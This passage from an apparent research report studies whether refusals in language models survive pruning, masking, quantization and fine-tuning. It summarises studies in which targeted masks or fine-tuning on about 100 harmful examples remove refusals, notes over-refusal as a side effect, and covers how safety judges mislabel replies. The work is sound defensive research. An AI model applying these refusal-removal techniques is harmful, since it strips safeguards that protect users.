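No published study appears to have measured this conflict for refusals. It could plausibly arise because a shallow subnetwork must determine whether to refuse by its last remaining layer, while the complete model has later layers that can correct a false alarm. Training early layers to do this sooner might make the complete model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

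### Rounding, single weights and retraining

A mask switches parts on or off, so it can't describe quantization, which rounds a model's weights. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on phones and other local devices, warns that both quantization and pruning can weaken safety. Kaya's measurements showed that rounding can increase or decrease refusals. People often both prune and quantize a model, so developers should test each subnetwork at the precision its users will run.

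Masks over single weights are possible in principle, but an 8-billion-parameter model has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ such masks. Random sampling is also a poor way to find the dangerous masks. Zong and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues (2024) that traced safety to about 3% of a model's weights. A random cut of that size would miss nearly all of the weights that a targeted cut could remove.

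Fine-tuning is the most serious change outside the family of subnetworks covered by training, because it can add new behaviour to whatever layers remain. Fine-tuning a pruned model to restore its performance can leave refusals low if the data includes no safety examples, and fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data does far more damage. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples each. The models refused at least 91% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards.

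The researchers then tested whether protecting the right layers would preserve refusals. They copied the original model's internal state into the damaged model, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals came back. In Llama-3.1-8B this happened around layer 15 of 32. They froze the first 18 layers, so that training couldn't change them, and repeated the attack. Refusals still fell to 1% or less, and the depth at which they could be recovered moved to layer 27 or 28. Freezing layers also failed on the other five models.

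Freezing the layers reduced the harm somewhat. Llama Guard classified 23% to 63% of OLMo-2-13B's replies as unsafe with the layers frozen, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. Freezing also protected against fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. After five examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with frozen layers and at most 5% without them, but the protection had collapsed at 25 examples.

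None of these models had learned to refuse with parts missing, so the study doesn't test random-subnetwork training directly. But it gives little reason to expect that refusals trained this way would survive harmful fine-tuning. Even when fine-tuning could change only the first four layers, refusal rates fell to 32% or less in all six models. Backup routes elsewhere in the network might not help if a few retrained layers can override them.

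### When someone chooses the mask

Training on random masks gives no guarantee against someone who searches for the worst one, because a mask too rare to appear in training can still be easy to find. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and gave each output unit of its feed-forward matrices a switch. They trained the switches so that a small group of units would produce refusals and the rest of the model would produce harmful answers. This took only 100 training prompts and 50 updates.

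The table shows the effect of removing either the group, which made up less than 1% of the units, or a random group of the same size. Each cell gives the share of 159 harmful prompts that the model refused, followed by the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

| Model | Intact | Chosen units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55%, 48% | 0%, 91% | 38%, 49% |
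| Qwen2.5-7B | 61%, 33% | 1%, 89% | 23%, 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36%, 42% | 1%, 88% | 42%, 35% |

The random results come from one draw per model, and all three models refused unreliably before any cut. The Llama and Qwen models had not yet had safety training. Still, the chosen cut was far worse than the random one in all three models. In Mistral the random cut slightly raised refusals, so a developer who tested only that cut would have seen no problem.

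Separate searches of the same model found groups that overlapped by only 26%, and Yu and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant. But refusals did not survive the removal of one group, which suggests that the other groups were not working backups.

A developer can train against chosen masks, as Ying and colleagues did, and this helps a great deal. But the developer has to finish training before release, and anyone with the weights can then search for a mask the training missed. Tests on random masks can put a confidence bound on the share that fail, but an attacker needs to find only one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples may be an even simpler way to remove refusals. Training on random subnetworks is therefore better suited to protecting people who cut a model down for ordinary reasons and never check whether it still refuses.

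## How would one measure whether refusals hold across subnetworks?

A developer would give the same harmful and harmless prompts to many subnetworks and record how often each one refuses, helps or writes something useless. Testing random subnetworks would show how common failures are, while searching for weak ones would show how bad failures can get. No published study appears to have done both for subnetworks formed by removing layers. The results would depend on automatic judges, which can make serious mistakes on the odd replies that damaged models write.

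### What to record for each subnetwork

Replies to harmful prompts fall into three groups. Some are genuine refusals, some give harmful help, and some do neither because they are incoherent or confused. If $R(m)$, $A(m)$ and $U(m)$ are the shares of these groups under mask $m$, then

$$R(m) + A(m) + U(m) = 1.$$

The attack success rate $A(m)$ can therefore fall because the model refuses more or because it has broken down. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues disabled 200 of Qwen's attention heads, 46% of its replies were confused apologies. Counting only harmful answers would treat these replies as safe, and searching for "I'm sorry" would record them as refusals.

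Elluru and colleagues identified the 30 components of LLaVA-1.6 that seemed to matter most for refusal, then pruned the other 51 in one of their tests. Harmful answers fell to 59.7%, but genuine refusals also fell, to 27.7%, because 12.6% of the replies were incoherent. Both rates were lower than after any of their other targeted cuts.

A high refusal rate can also mislead, because the model may have learned to refuse whenever parts are missing. The developer therefore has to measure over-refusal under the same mask. A low over-refusal rate isn't enough by itself, because a subnetwork that answers every harmless question with gibberish has an over-refusal rate of zero. *Imprint Reader* (2026), a study of edits to model weights, deals with this by sorting replies to harmless prompts into normal answers, over-refusals and garbled text.

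Matched pairs of prompts help show whether a subnetwork responds to harm or only to a topic. Elluru and colleagues built 420 pairs, each with a harmful input and a similar harmless one. In 226 pairs only the text differs, in 150 the text is neutral and the picture differs, and in 44 the harmful text appears inside the picture. The last two kinds would be especially useful for testing feature layers, because Bachu and colleagues tested only harmful text with harmless pictures.

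Ability scores can hide damage if they aren't corrected for guessing. After Dhoka and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, it kept 76% of its original score on a four-option knowledge test. But the original score was only 32%, and guessing gives 25%, so the pruned model did no better than chance. Even real success on a knowledge test is no evidence of safety, as FlexiDepth showed. The developer should use ability and coherence only to decide whether a subnetwork works well enough to belong in the family, and should set the cut-off before anyone sees the refusal results. Otherwise, it would be too easy to dismiss an unsafe subnetwork as broken.

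### Summary figures for a family

With these measurements for many subnetworks, the developer can report four figures:

- the mean attack success rate, weighted by how often people use each subnetwork if that is known;
- the worst rate found;
- the 95th percentile, which is the rate that 95% of subnetworks stay at or below;
- the share of prompts whose outcome flips between the complete model and the subnetwork.

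The mean failure rate can hide a bad subnetwork, while the highest measured rate is partly due to chance. Suppose 300 subnetworks all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each is tested on 400 prompts. If their sampling errors are independent, the highest measured rate will typically be about 8%. Retesting the few subnetworks with the highest rates on new prompts shows whether they are really worse than the rest. The 95th percentile is less sensitive to a single extreme result. With 300 randomly sampled subnetworks, the ninth-highest measured rate is an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

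*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced flips as a way to compare compressed models with their originals. Suppose that, out of $N$ harmful prompts, $b$ change from a safe reply to a harmful one when parts go missing, and $c$ change the other way. Then

$$A(m) - A(\text{full}) = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad F(m) = \frac{b+c}{N},$$

where $F(m)$ is the share of flips. If 9% of prompts become harmful and 8% become safe, the attack success rate rises by only one point although 17% of outcomes have changed. Singh (2026) found the same pattern in ability tests, as Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports from 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The typical share of flips was about five times the typical change in score. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right.

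Trivial changes to a model also cause flips, so a high share of flips does not always mean that safety was lost. Kaya rounded three small models to 8 bits, which barely affects their predictions, and the judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. The overall rate of harmful answers did not change detectably. Kaya had supplied the first words of a compliant answer, which leaves many replies on the border between helping and refusing. Labels might flip less often on ordinary prompts. A developer should measure flips in an 8-bit copy of the complete model for comparison, and report $b$ and $c$ separately.

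### How many prompts and subnetworks?

The number of prompts depends on how small a loss of safety the test has to rule out. Suppose the developer wants to show that a subnetwork's attack success rate is less than $\mu$ above the complete model's. Singh's formula gives the number needed when both models answer the same prompts:

$$N \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,F}{\mu^2}.$$

The first constant limits to 5% the chance of passing a subnetwork that is exactly $\mu$ worse. The second gives a subnetwork that is no worse an 80% chance of passing. Singh applies the formula to changes in either direction, for which it understates the number of prompts needed, but here only an increase matters. If 10% of outcomes flip, ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points takes about 250 prompts, and ruling out a rise of 2 points takes about 1,550.

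Existing prompt collections are large enough for the looser test but not the stricter one. *Imprint Reader* combines four standard sets into 1,253 harmful prompts and two others into 350 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts are plain requests, so the developer would need to add disguised ones, the kind that exposed FlexiDepth's failures.

The number of subnetworks is a separate question. If a share $f$ of the family would fail the test, the chance that $n$ random subnetworks all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of failures that is still plausible:

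$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 random subnetworks all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the family would fail. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 subnetworks with no failures.

This bound doesn't measure how bad the remaining failures are. A 32-layer model has 35,960 subnetworks with four layers missing, so about 360 of them could still fail, and one of those might answer every harmful request. The bound also applies only to the family of subnetworks and the sampling method used. Testing random four-layer cuts doesn't measure whether refusals hold under early exits. If the developer trains on the failures, the retrained model needs a new random sample.

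A subnetwork can also pass the test by chance even if its true rate of harmful answers is too high. Suppose a subnetwork passes if it gives at most 20 harmful answers to 400 prompts, which is 5%. One with a true rate of 6% would pass nearly a quarter of the time. Allowing only 12 harmful answers lowers the chance of passing to under 5% for any subnetwork whose true rate is 5% or more.

### Searching for the weakest masks

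To find the worst subnetwork, the developer also needs a directed search. For cuts of four layers, it could work like this:

1. Remove each of the 32 layers in turn, and keep the removal that produces the most harmful answers while leaving the model coherent.
2. Repeat with the remaining layers until four are missing. This takes 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 122 tests.
3. Try swapping each missing layer for one that is still present, which takes 4 × 28 = 112 tests, and keep the best swap. Repeat until no swap makes the model more harmful.
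4. Start again from several random masks, and retest the worst result on prompts that the search did not use.

The restarts matter because a model with backups may look safe until several particular layers are removed together. A search that removes one layer at a time might never reach that combination. The coherence requirement keeps the search from spending time on subnetworks nobody would use.

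Huang, Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to test every combination of attention heads, so they ranked the heads separately for each prompt. A search for weak subnetworks has to find one mask that works across many prompts instead.

The search result is a lower limit on the worst case, since a longer search might find something worse. The developer should therefore report it separately from the random results, along with the number of masks tested. When comparing two trained models, the developer should run a separate search on each with the same number of tests, because the masks that break refusals in one may not break them in the other. If a family of subnetworks is small, such as a model's early exits, the developer can test every member instead of sampling or searching.

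### When the judge is wrong

All these figures depend on a person or program labelling thousands of replies. Searching for refusal phrases takes little compute but is error-prone. Dhoka and colleagues found that their program had missed refusals from Llama-3.2 because the model writes "can't" with a curly apostrophe. They corrected all the published scores, but their automatic planner had already used some of the incorrect ones.

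Bachu and colleagues found faults in two more sophisticated tools when they tested early exits from an image encoder. Perspective API gave "I'm sorry" a toxicity score of 1.7, but a refusal that repeated the user's request to write a manual on sexual harassment scored 42. Llama Guard labelled a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. It also flagged the reply "Yes, I can make a bomb using common household items", which contains no instructions.

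Errors like these can distort a comparison between subnetworks even when the overall average looks right. On the AdvBench requests with everyday photographs, Llama Guard and human volunteers both judged about 62.5% of LLaVA-1.5's replies harmful on average, but their results for each group of encoder layers differed greatly.

| Encoder layers | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (volunteers) |
|---|---|---|
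| Early (1–8) | 83.3% | 39.7% |
| Middle (9–16) | 53.5% | 83.3% |
| Late (17–24) | 51.2% | 64.4% |

The volunteers rated only a small sample, but gaps of 30 to 44 points are too large to ignore. A developer who relied on Llama Guard would focus on the early layers, even though the volunteers found the middle layers most dangerous.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges can also do badly on complete models they were not validated on. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies to plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing, to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Each subnetwork is in effect a new model, so a judge that works on the complete model may not work on its subnetworks.

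If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the others. The true attack success rate is then

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{judged}} - w}{s - w}.$$

Two subnetworks with the same judged rate of 10% can have different true rates of harmful replies. If the judge catches 60% of harmful replies from one subnetwork and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the true rate is about 14%. If it catches 90% from the other and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the true rate is zero. The developer therefore has to estimate the judge's errors separately for the complete model, light cuts and heavy cuts.

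Checking the judge takes human labels, and Kaya reduced the number needed by labelling only some of the pairs of replies from the original and compressed models. These were every pair that the judge had labelled differently, plus a random sample of the pairs where its labels matched. Kaya did all the labelling alone, without knowing which model had written which reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, but the rate based on the human labels was 38.3%. Part of the gap came from cutting replies off at 128 tokens, often just after a model had stopped hedging and begun to help. Longer limits would avoid many of these disagreements. It would also be better to have several people label the same replies and measure how often they agree.

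### Noise between runs

A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, because chat models usually choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds, for 20 replies per prompt from each model. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all have the same label. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, which was true of 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts.

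Instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Models may not consistently classify reproducing a song or a book as harmful, so a test of subnetworks should report results for copyright prompts separately.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely word, but labels still changed on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, partly because small rounding differences on graphics cards can change the text. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply with all five seeds for only 154 prompts (17.6%). The judge gave different labels to identical replies for nine of those prompts, probably in part because the judge itself ran at a temperature above zero. Both problems are avoidable, at least in some software. When Kaya generated 100 replies twice with each of two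 models, the text was identical every time.

For a first pass over hundreds of subnetworks, one reply per prompt at temperature zero is good enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label from five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. The weakest subnetworks then need repeated tests at the temperature people will use. The developer should count every harmful reply instead of taking the majority, because a model that refuses three times out of four will still help a user who keeps asking.

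Training adds another kind of noise, because the same method can produce a better or worse model depending on the random seed. Dhoka and colleagues found four statistically significant gains in maths over the simplest healing method when they allowed only for the choice of test questions. When they also allowed for differences between training runs, only one remained significant.

### A decisive experiment

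LLaVA-1.5 would be a good base model because its 32-layer language model and 24-layer image encoder allow tests of depth, width and feature layer together. Every version would start from the same weights and see the same harmful and harmless prompts in the same order. At each training step, the complete model would process one batch of prompts. The treatment of another batch would differ:

- In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the complete model also processes this batch.
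- In fixed-mask training, one of four masks applies, and these masks never change.
- In random-mask training, a new mask applies at each step.

All three versions then process the same number of tokens and make the same number of updates. Dhoka and colleagues showed why equal budgets matter when they tested a planner that chose data for healing. The planner looked useful until they gave the simplest method the 3.48 million extra tokens that the planner had used for its trials. With those tokens, the simplest method did at least as well. The fixed-mask version tests whether varying the masks helps or whether training with any missing parts is enough. Both masked versions would use the same masks on harmful and harmless prompts.

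Training would use masks that vary only depth and feature layer, not width. It would also exclude some masks on those two axes. For the encoder, the excluded masks should cover a run of neighbouring layers, such as 12 to 16, because features from a single excluded layer would closely resemble those from the layers beside it. For depth, the researchers could find a pair of layers whose joint removal badly weakens refusal in the original model, and exclude every mask that removes both.

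Each method needs at least five training runs with different seeds. The researchers would then test the complete model, all 24 encoder layers, 300 of the excluded depth masks and 300 width cuts, and run a directed search on each finished model. Before these runs, a small trial should confirm that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the excluded subnetworks coherent but unsafe, since random masks can't improve subnetworks that already refuse reliably.

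The researchers should also publish how they will interpret each possible result before they begin. This is rare in related work. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

| Result on excluded subnetworks | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Random masks lower the mean attack success rate by at least 10 points compared with both other methods, in depth, width and feature layer | Strong support for the idea |
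| The same gain in depth and feature layer, but not in width | Refusals carry over to new masks, but each axis needs its own training |
| Random and fixed masks finish within 3 points of each other | Variety adds little |
| Ordinary fine-tuning finishes within 3 points of random masks | Masks are unnecessary |
| Harmful answers fall, but over-refusal or incoherent replies rise by more than 5 points | The model has not learned to refuse selectively |
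| The mean improves, but the directed search finds coherent masks as unsafe as before | The training helps typical users but does not give worst-case refusal invariance |

Random-mask training would also fail if it made the complete model noticeably worse, for example by raising its attack success rate or over-refusal by more than 2 points. Detecting a change that small takes more prompts than the other comparisons, but only the complete model has to be tested on them. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and its refusals were never very reliable, so a positive result would need to be repeated on a newer model before a developer relied on it.

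## What would it cost, and would protecting each submodel separately be cheaper?

Training on random subnetworks would take roughly two to five times as much compute as ordinary safety fine-tuning, and testing the result could take more compute than training it. A developer who releases a few known sizes would do better to train and test each one separately. Joint training is more useful when there are too many subnetworks to handle individually, or when someone else chooses them.

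### The training bill

Suppose a developer safety-tunes LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, for 10,000 steps. Each step uses ten examples of about 1,000 tokens, more than half of them for the image. The total is 100,000 examples, close to the 97,000 that Coalson and Hong process over ten rounds of fail-closed training.

For each token, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about four. One step therefore needs

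$$6 \times (7\times 10^{9}) \times 10^{4} = 4.2\times 10^{14}$$

operations. A data-centre graphics card that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would finish a step in 2.1 seconds and the whole run in 5.8 hours. In the table, a pass means one forward and one backward pass over the batch.

| Training plan | Passes per update | Card-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 1 | 5.8 |
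| One random mask, without the complete model | 1 | 5.8 |
| One random mask plus the complete model | 2 | 11.7 |
| Four random masks plus the complete model | 5 | 29.2 |
| A separate 10,000-step run for each of 24 feature layers | 1 in each run | 140 |

(A frozen reference model adds about a sixth of a pass to each update.)

Some masks take less compute than a full pass. If each mask removes four of the language model's 32 layers, the four-mask plan takes about 26 hours instead of 29. Changing the feature layer saves almost no time, because the language model stays complete. Attention-head dropout as Huang and colleagues implement it doesn't save much either, because their program still computes every head's output. Using forward passes to compare four masks, then training only on the worst one and the complete model, would take about as much compute as three full passes instead of five.

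At an assumed $3 per card-hour, ordinary training costs about $17 and the 24 separate runs cost about $420. Both are small sums for a model of this size. Training a 70-billion-parameter model would cost ten times as much.

The last row overstates the advantage of joint training because each separate run gives its layer 10,000 updates, while the joint run, which uses one random layer per step, gives each layer only about 417. Twenty-four separate runs of 417 steps would take 5.8 hours, half as long as the joint run that includes the complete model. Joint training saves computing only if an update with one layer's features also improves refusals with the others. The two plans take the same time if each separate run needs 833 steps, but nobody has measured how many it would need.

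The compute used by the most similar methods suggests that the multiplier is manageable. Coalson and Hong count one forward and one backward pass per update for ordinary refusal training and for DeepRefusal, about two of each for fail-closed training, and 11 of each for latent adversarial training. They estimate that using fewer rounds, LoRA adapters and a quarter of the data would together cut the compute for fail-closed training by a factor of about eight. On Gemma2-2B, the smaller dataset alone raised the average attack success rate from 1.1% to 2.2%.

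Ten thousand steps may also be more than necessary. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on about 2,000 examples, using each one twice. They used preference training, which compares a good reply with a bad one and keeps a frozen second copy of the model in memory. Reinforcement learning would take more compute than the table shows, because the subnetwork has to generate every reply it learns from. Bachu and colleagues also trained on each small batch 20 to 30 times.

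### The testing bill

Each additional subnetwork tested takes more compute. A test might use 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, each with a picture and 420 tokens of text including the reply, and an 8-billion-parameter judge to read the text. That would take about $1.7\times10^{16}$ operations, or 1/250 of the ordinary training run. But models write one token at a time, which uses a graphics card less efficiently than training does. At a quarter of the training speed, testing each subnetwork would take about five and a half minutes.

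| What the developer tests | Subnetworks | Card-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three released sizes | 3 | 0.3 |
| Every encoder layer | 24 | 2.2 |
| One short search for the weakest four-layer cut | 234 | 21.5 |
| A random sample of masks | 300 | 27.6 |
| A larger random sample | 3,000 | 276 |

Testing 300 masks takes almost five times as much compute as ordinary training. Checks during training can also be slow. Testing ten masks every 500 steps would mean 200 tests, which would take 18 hours with all 800 prompts or 2.3 hours with 100. Using fewer prompts makes the results less precise. With 150 to 300 test items per ability, Dhoka and colleagues had error margins of about ten percentage points.

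They also advise researchers to count the compute used by trial runs and their evaluations, but their own comparison of healing plans counted the training tokens for 21 trials and left out the 21 evaluations. Leaving out evaluation would make the total badly misleading for random-mask training, where evaluation may use more compute than training.

Hand-labelling adds to the cost. If the judge's error rate has to be estimated separately for the complete model, light cuts and heavy cuts, with 240 hand-labelled replies for each, someone has to read 720 replies. At a minute each, that takes 12 hours.

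### What could get worse

The most similar methods only slightly reduced the complete model's abilities. Fail-closed training lowered general accuracy by half a point on average, and Addition by Subtraction changed knowledge scores by between –3.2 and +0.7 points. Layer-wise PPO lowered accuracy on questions about photographs by 0.8 points with late-layer features and 0.7 with middle-layer ones. But none of these methods trained the complete model alongside dozens of smaller ones. That could be harder, because in nested models, giving the smaller sizes a larger share of the training made the largest one worse.

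Developers can trade some safety for less over-refusal. Coalson and Hong varied the weight on preserving harmless answers in Gemma2-2B from 0 to 2. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. That trade is worthwhile, but they measured it on the complete model. A weight that suits the complete model may leave a weak subnetwork refusing too many harmless prompts.

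Refusals may also improve slowly when many subnetworks share the updates. In 10,000 steps, each of 24 feature layers gets 417 updates, but each of 300 depth masks gets 33. Dhoka and colleagues restored refusals in pruned models with 239 to 371 updates, so 417 might be enough even if training on one layer doesn't improve refusals on the others, but 33 probably wouldn't be enough unless what the model learns under one mask carries over to others.

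More compute may not help if the masks are poorly chosen. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared several kinds of training on Gemma-2-2B, using the same number of examples for each, and then deleted the trained model's safety neurons with TwinBreak. The harm score was 0.71 before training, 0.52 after training with no neurons removed, 0.50 with random neurons removed during training, and 0.23 with safety neurons removed during training. Doubling the length of training with safety neurons removed raised the score to 0.32. This is consistent with the Mask2Shield experiment, and again the masks were small, covering about 5% of the neurons they were drawn from.

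### Training or healing each size

Protecting each size separately takes little computing when there are only a few. Nemotron Elastic has three versions, with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters. Three equally long safety runs, one for each version, would take 2.25 times as much computing as one run on the largest. If each run used 100 million tokens, as in the LLaVA example, the total would be under 0.3% of the 110 billion tokens used to make the nested model.

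The larger burden is storage. Once each size has its own safety training, the three sizes no longer share one set of weights, and the developer has to distribute 27 billion parameters instead of 12 billion. A small adapter for each size avoids most of this increase, provided the software always loads the right one.

Distillation can keep the weights shared, as long as the training text includes harmful prompts that the large model refuses. If one token in a thousand came from such data, that would be 110 million tokens, more than the whole LLaVA example uses. The model's own refusals seem to make better targets than refusals from other sources. On Gemma2-2B, Coalson and Hong got a 47% lower attack success rate, in relative terms, with the model's own answers than with a fixed set from other sources. However, distillation has only been shown to work for general ability, and it covers only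 the submodel sizes included in training.

Healing a single cut takes even less compute. Training the example's 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens, the amount that restored refusals in the four small pruned models, would take three and a half minutes. About 200 cuts could be healed in the time one joint run takes. Dhoka and colleagues did much of their work on laptop graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. Raising the budget from 1 million to 4.48 million tokens improved maths in all four models but barely changed their safety scores, so refusals don't seem to need the longer run.

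Work on models that lost refusals through fine-tuning also suggests that repairs can be quick. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that training on one safety example restored refusals to their earlier level, and that adding more mainly reduced performance on the model's task. Those models still had all their layers, so a pruned model might need more examples.

A quick repair still needs proper testing, because it can make the model worse. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a medical assistant, built on Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after fine-tuning. Editing the weights took 2.9 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%. The same kind of edit at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy from about 51% to 20.7%.

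The main weakness of healing is that the person who prunes the model has to do it and include refusal data. Someone who only wants a faster model may do neither.

### Pruning around refusal

Another option is to leave the weights alone and choose more carefully what to prune. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) does this with Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. The method extends Probe Pruning, which chooses what to remove while the model runs, based on the prompts it receives.

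The method removes input channels, meaning columns of a weight matrix together with the signals that feed them. Beforehand, the researchers record how active each channel is on general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. The model then handles each new batch of prompts in five steps:

1. It picks out the tokens with the strongest internal states to form a small probe.
2. It runs the probe a few layers ahead, which costs much less than running the whole prompt.
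3. It compares the probe's channel activity with the stored records for harmless and harmful prompts.
4. It scores the channels and removes the lowest-scoring ones, but protects a reserved group if the activity looks harmful.
5. It runs the full prompt through the channels that remain.

The score for channel $k$ combines the strength of its signal, $X_k$, with the size of the weights that use it:

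$$I_k = \lVert X_k \rVert_2^2\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{i,k}|^4}.$$

A channel can matter for refusal and still get a low score, so the third step acts as a gate. Let $p$ be the probe's activity, scaled so that it adds up to one across channels, and let $q_{\text{safe}}$ and $q_{\text{harm}}$ be the stored records on the same scale. The gate opens when $p$ is closer to the harmful record by at least a margin $\tau$:

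$$\text{KL}(p, q_{\text{safe}}) - \text{KL}(p, q_{\text{harm}}) \ge \tau.$$

(The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which contradicts its own description and is probably a misprint.)

When the gate opens, the method first keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, then fills the remaining places by score. Each feed-forward block in Llama-2-7B-Chat has 11,008 channels. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the method keeps 7,706 and can reserve up to 3,302 of those for safety. It prunes only the final matrix of each attention and feed-forward part, and leaves the first six and last three layers intact.

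Patel and colleagues tested the method on held-out prompts from WildJailbreak. At a ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a refusal rate of 0.57, compared with 0.38 under ordinary Probe Pruning and 0.32 under random pruning. The relative gains over Probe Pruning were smaller in Qwen2.5-14B (37%) and Gemma-3-12B (13%).

They also measured how accurately the pruned model separated harmful from harmless prompts, treating the unpruned model as perfect. The paper's text reports an accuracy of 0.741 for Llama-2 at the same ratio, against 0.575 for Probe Pruning. The false acceptance rate, or how often the model fails to refuse when it should, is 0.216 against 0.353. The table also lists 0.741, but it gives Probe Pruning an accuracy of 0.624 and lists false acceptance rates of 0.254 and 0.313. The new method does better in both sets of figures, but its advantage in false acceptance is 14 points in the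 text and only 6 in the table.

Even in the better results, the pruned model still accepted more than a fifth of the prompts it should have refused. The stored records and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so the gate may work less well on other kinds of harmful requests. The method also appears to choose channels for a whole batch of prompts (20 in these experiments), so one harmful prompt among 19 harmless ones might not open the gate.

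The approach needs no safety training, which makes it attractive to an operator who already prunes at run time. It can't protect a model from an engineer who uses different pruning software. The experiments also did not remove whole layers.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A separate filter checks the user's request, the model's reply or both. It works the same way whichever subnetwork generated the reply, so a single filter could cover every mask. It would still need testing on the strange text that damaged models produce.

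Dashtbani and Dmitrienko object that filters add work to every request and leave the model unchanged, so a user who gets past the filter meets no further protection. Filtering can also soon use more computing than the extra training. An 8-billion-parameter filter needs about 6.7 trillion operations to read 420 tokens. After about 625,000 replies of that length, it has used as much computing as the extra pass in the one-mask training plan. A smaller filter would take more replies to reach that point.

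Filters make the most sense on a server that the developer controls. On a phone, the filter could be larger than the model it guards. Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave the filter out.

### Known sizes and unknown ones

A developer shipping three known sizes should train and test each one for refusals. This takes a few training runs and less than an hour of automatic testing. If users can combine sizes within one reply, as in Star Elastic, the developer should test all nine pairings. Joint training would also be reasonable if keeping one set of weights matters, but the refusals would not need to carry over to any other size.

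The choice is less clear for the 24 feature layers. Separate adapters are practical if the layer in use is always known, but a joint adapter is safer if programmers can change the layer through a setting.

When a server chooses layers for each token, there are far too many combinations to train each one separately. The operator could instead, for example, filter replies or run every layer while the model reads the prompt. The second option helped FlexiDepth but increased over-refusal. Training on random masks would be worth trying alongside these, particularly if filtering every reply costs too much.

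The proposal is most useful when people download the weights and cut the model down themselves. The developer can't choose their masks, heal their models or make them run a filter, but safety training comes with the weights. The developer could also publish a refusal dataset and a short test script with the weights, which would take little work and help anyone willing to use them. For people who won't use them, training the model to refuse before releasing it may be the only protection the developer can provide.
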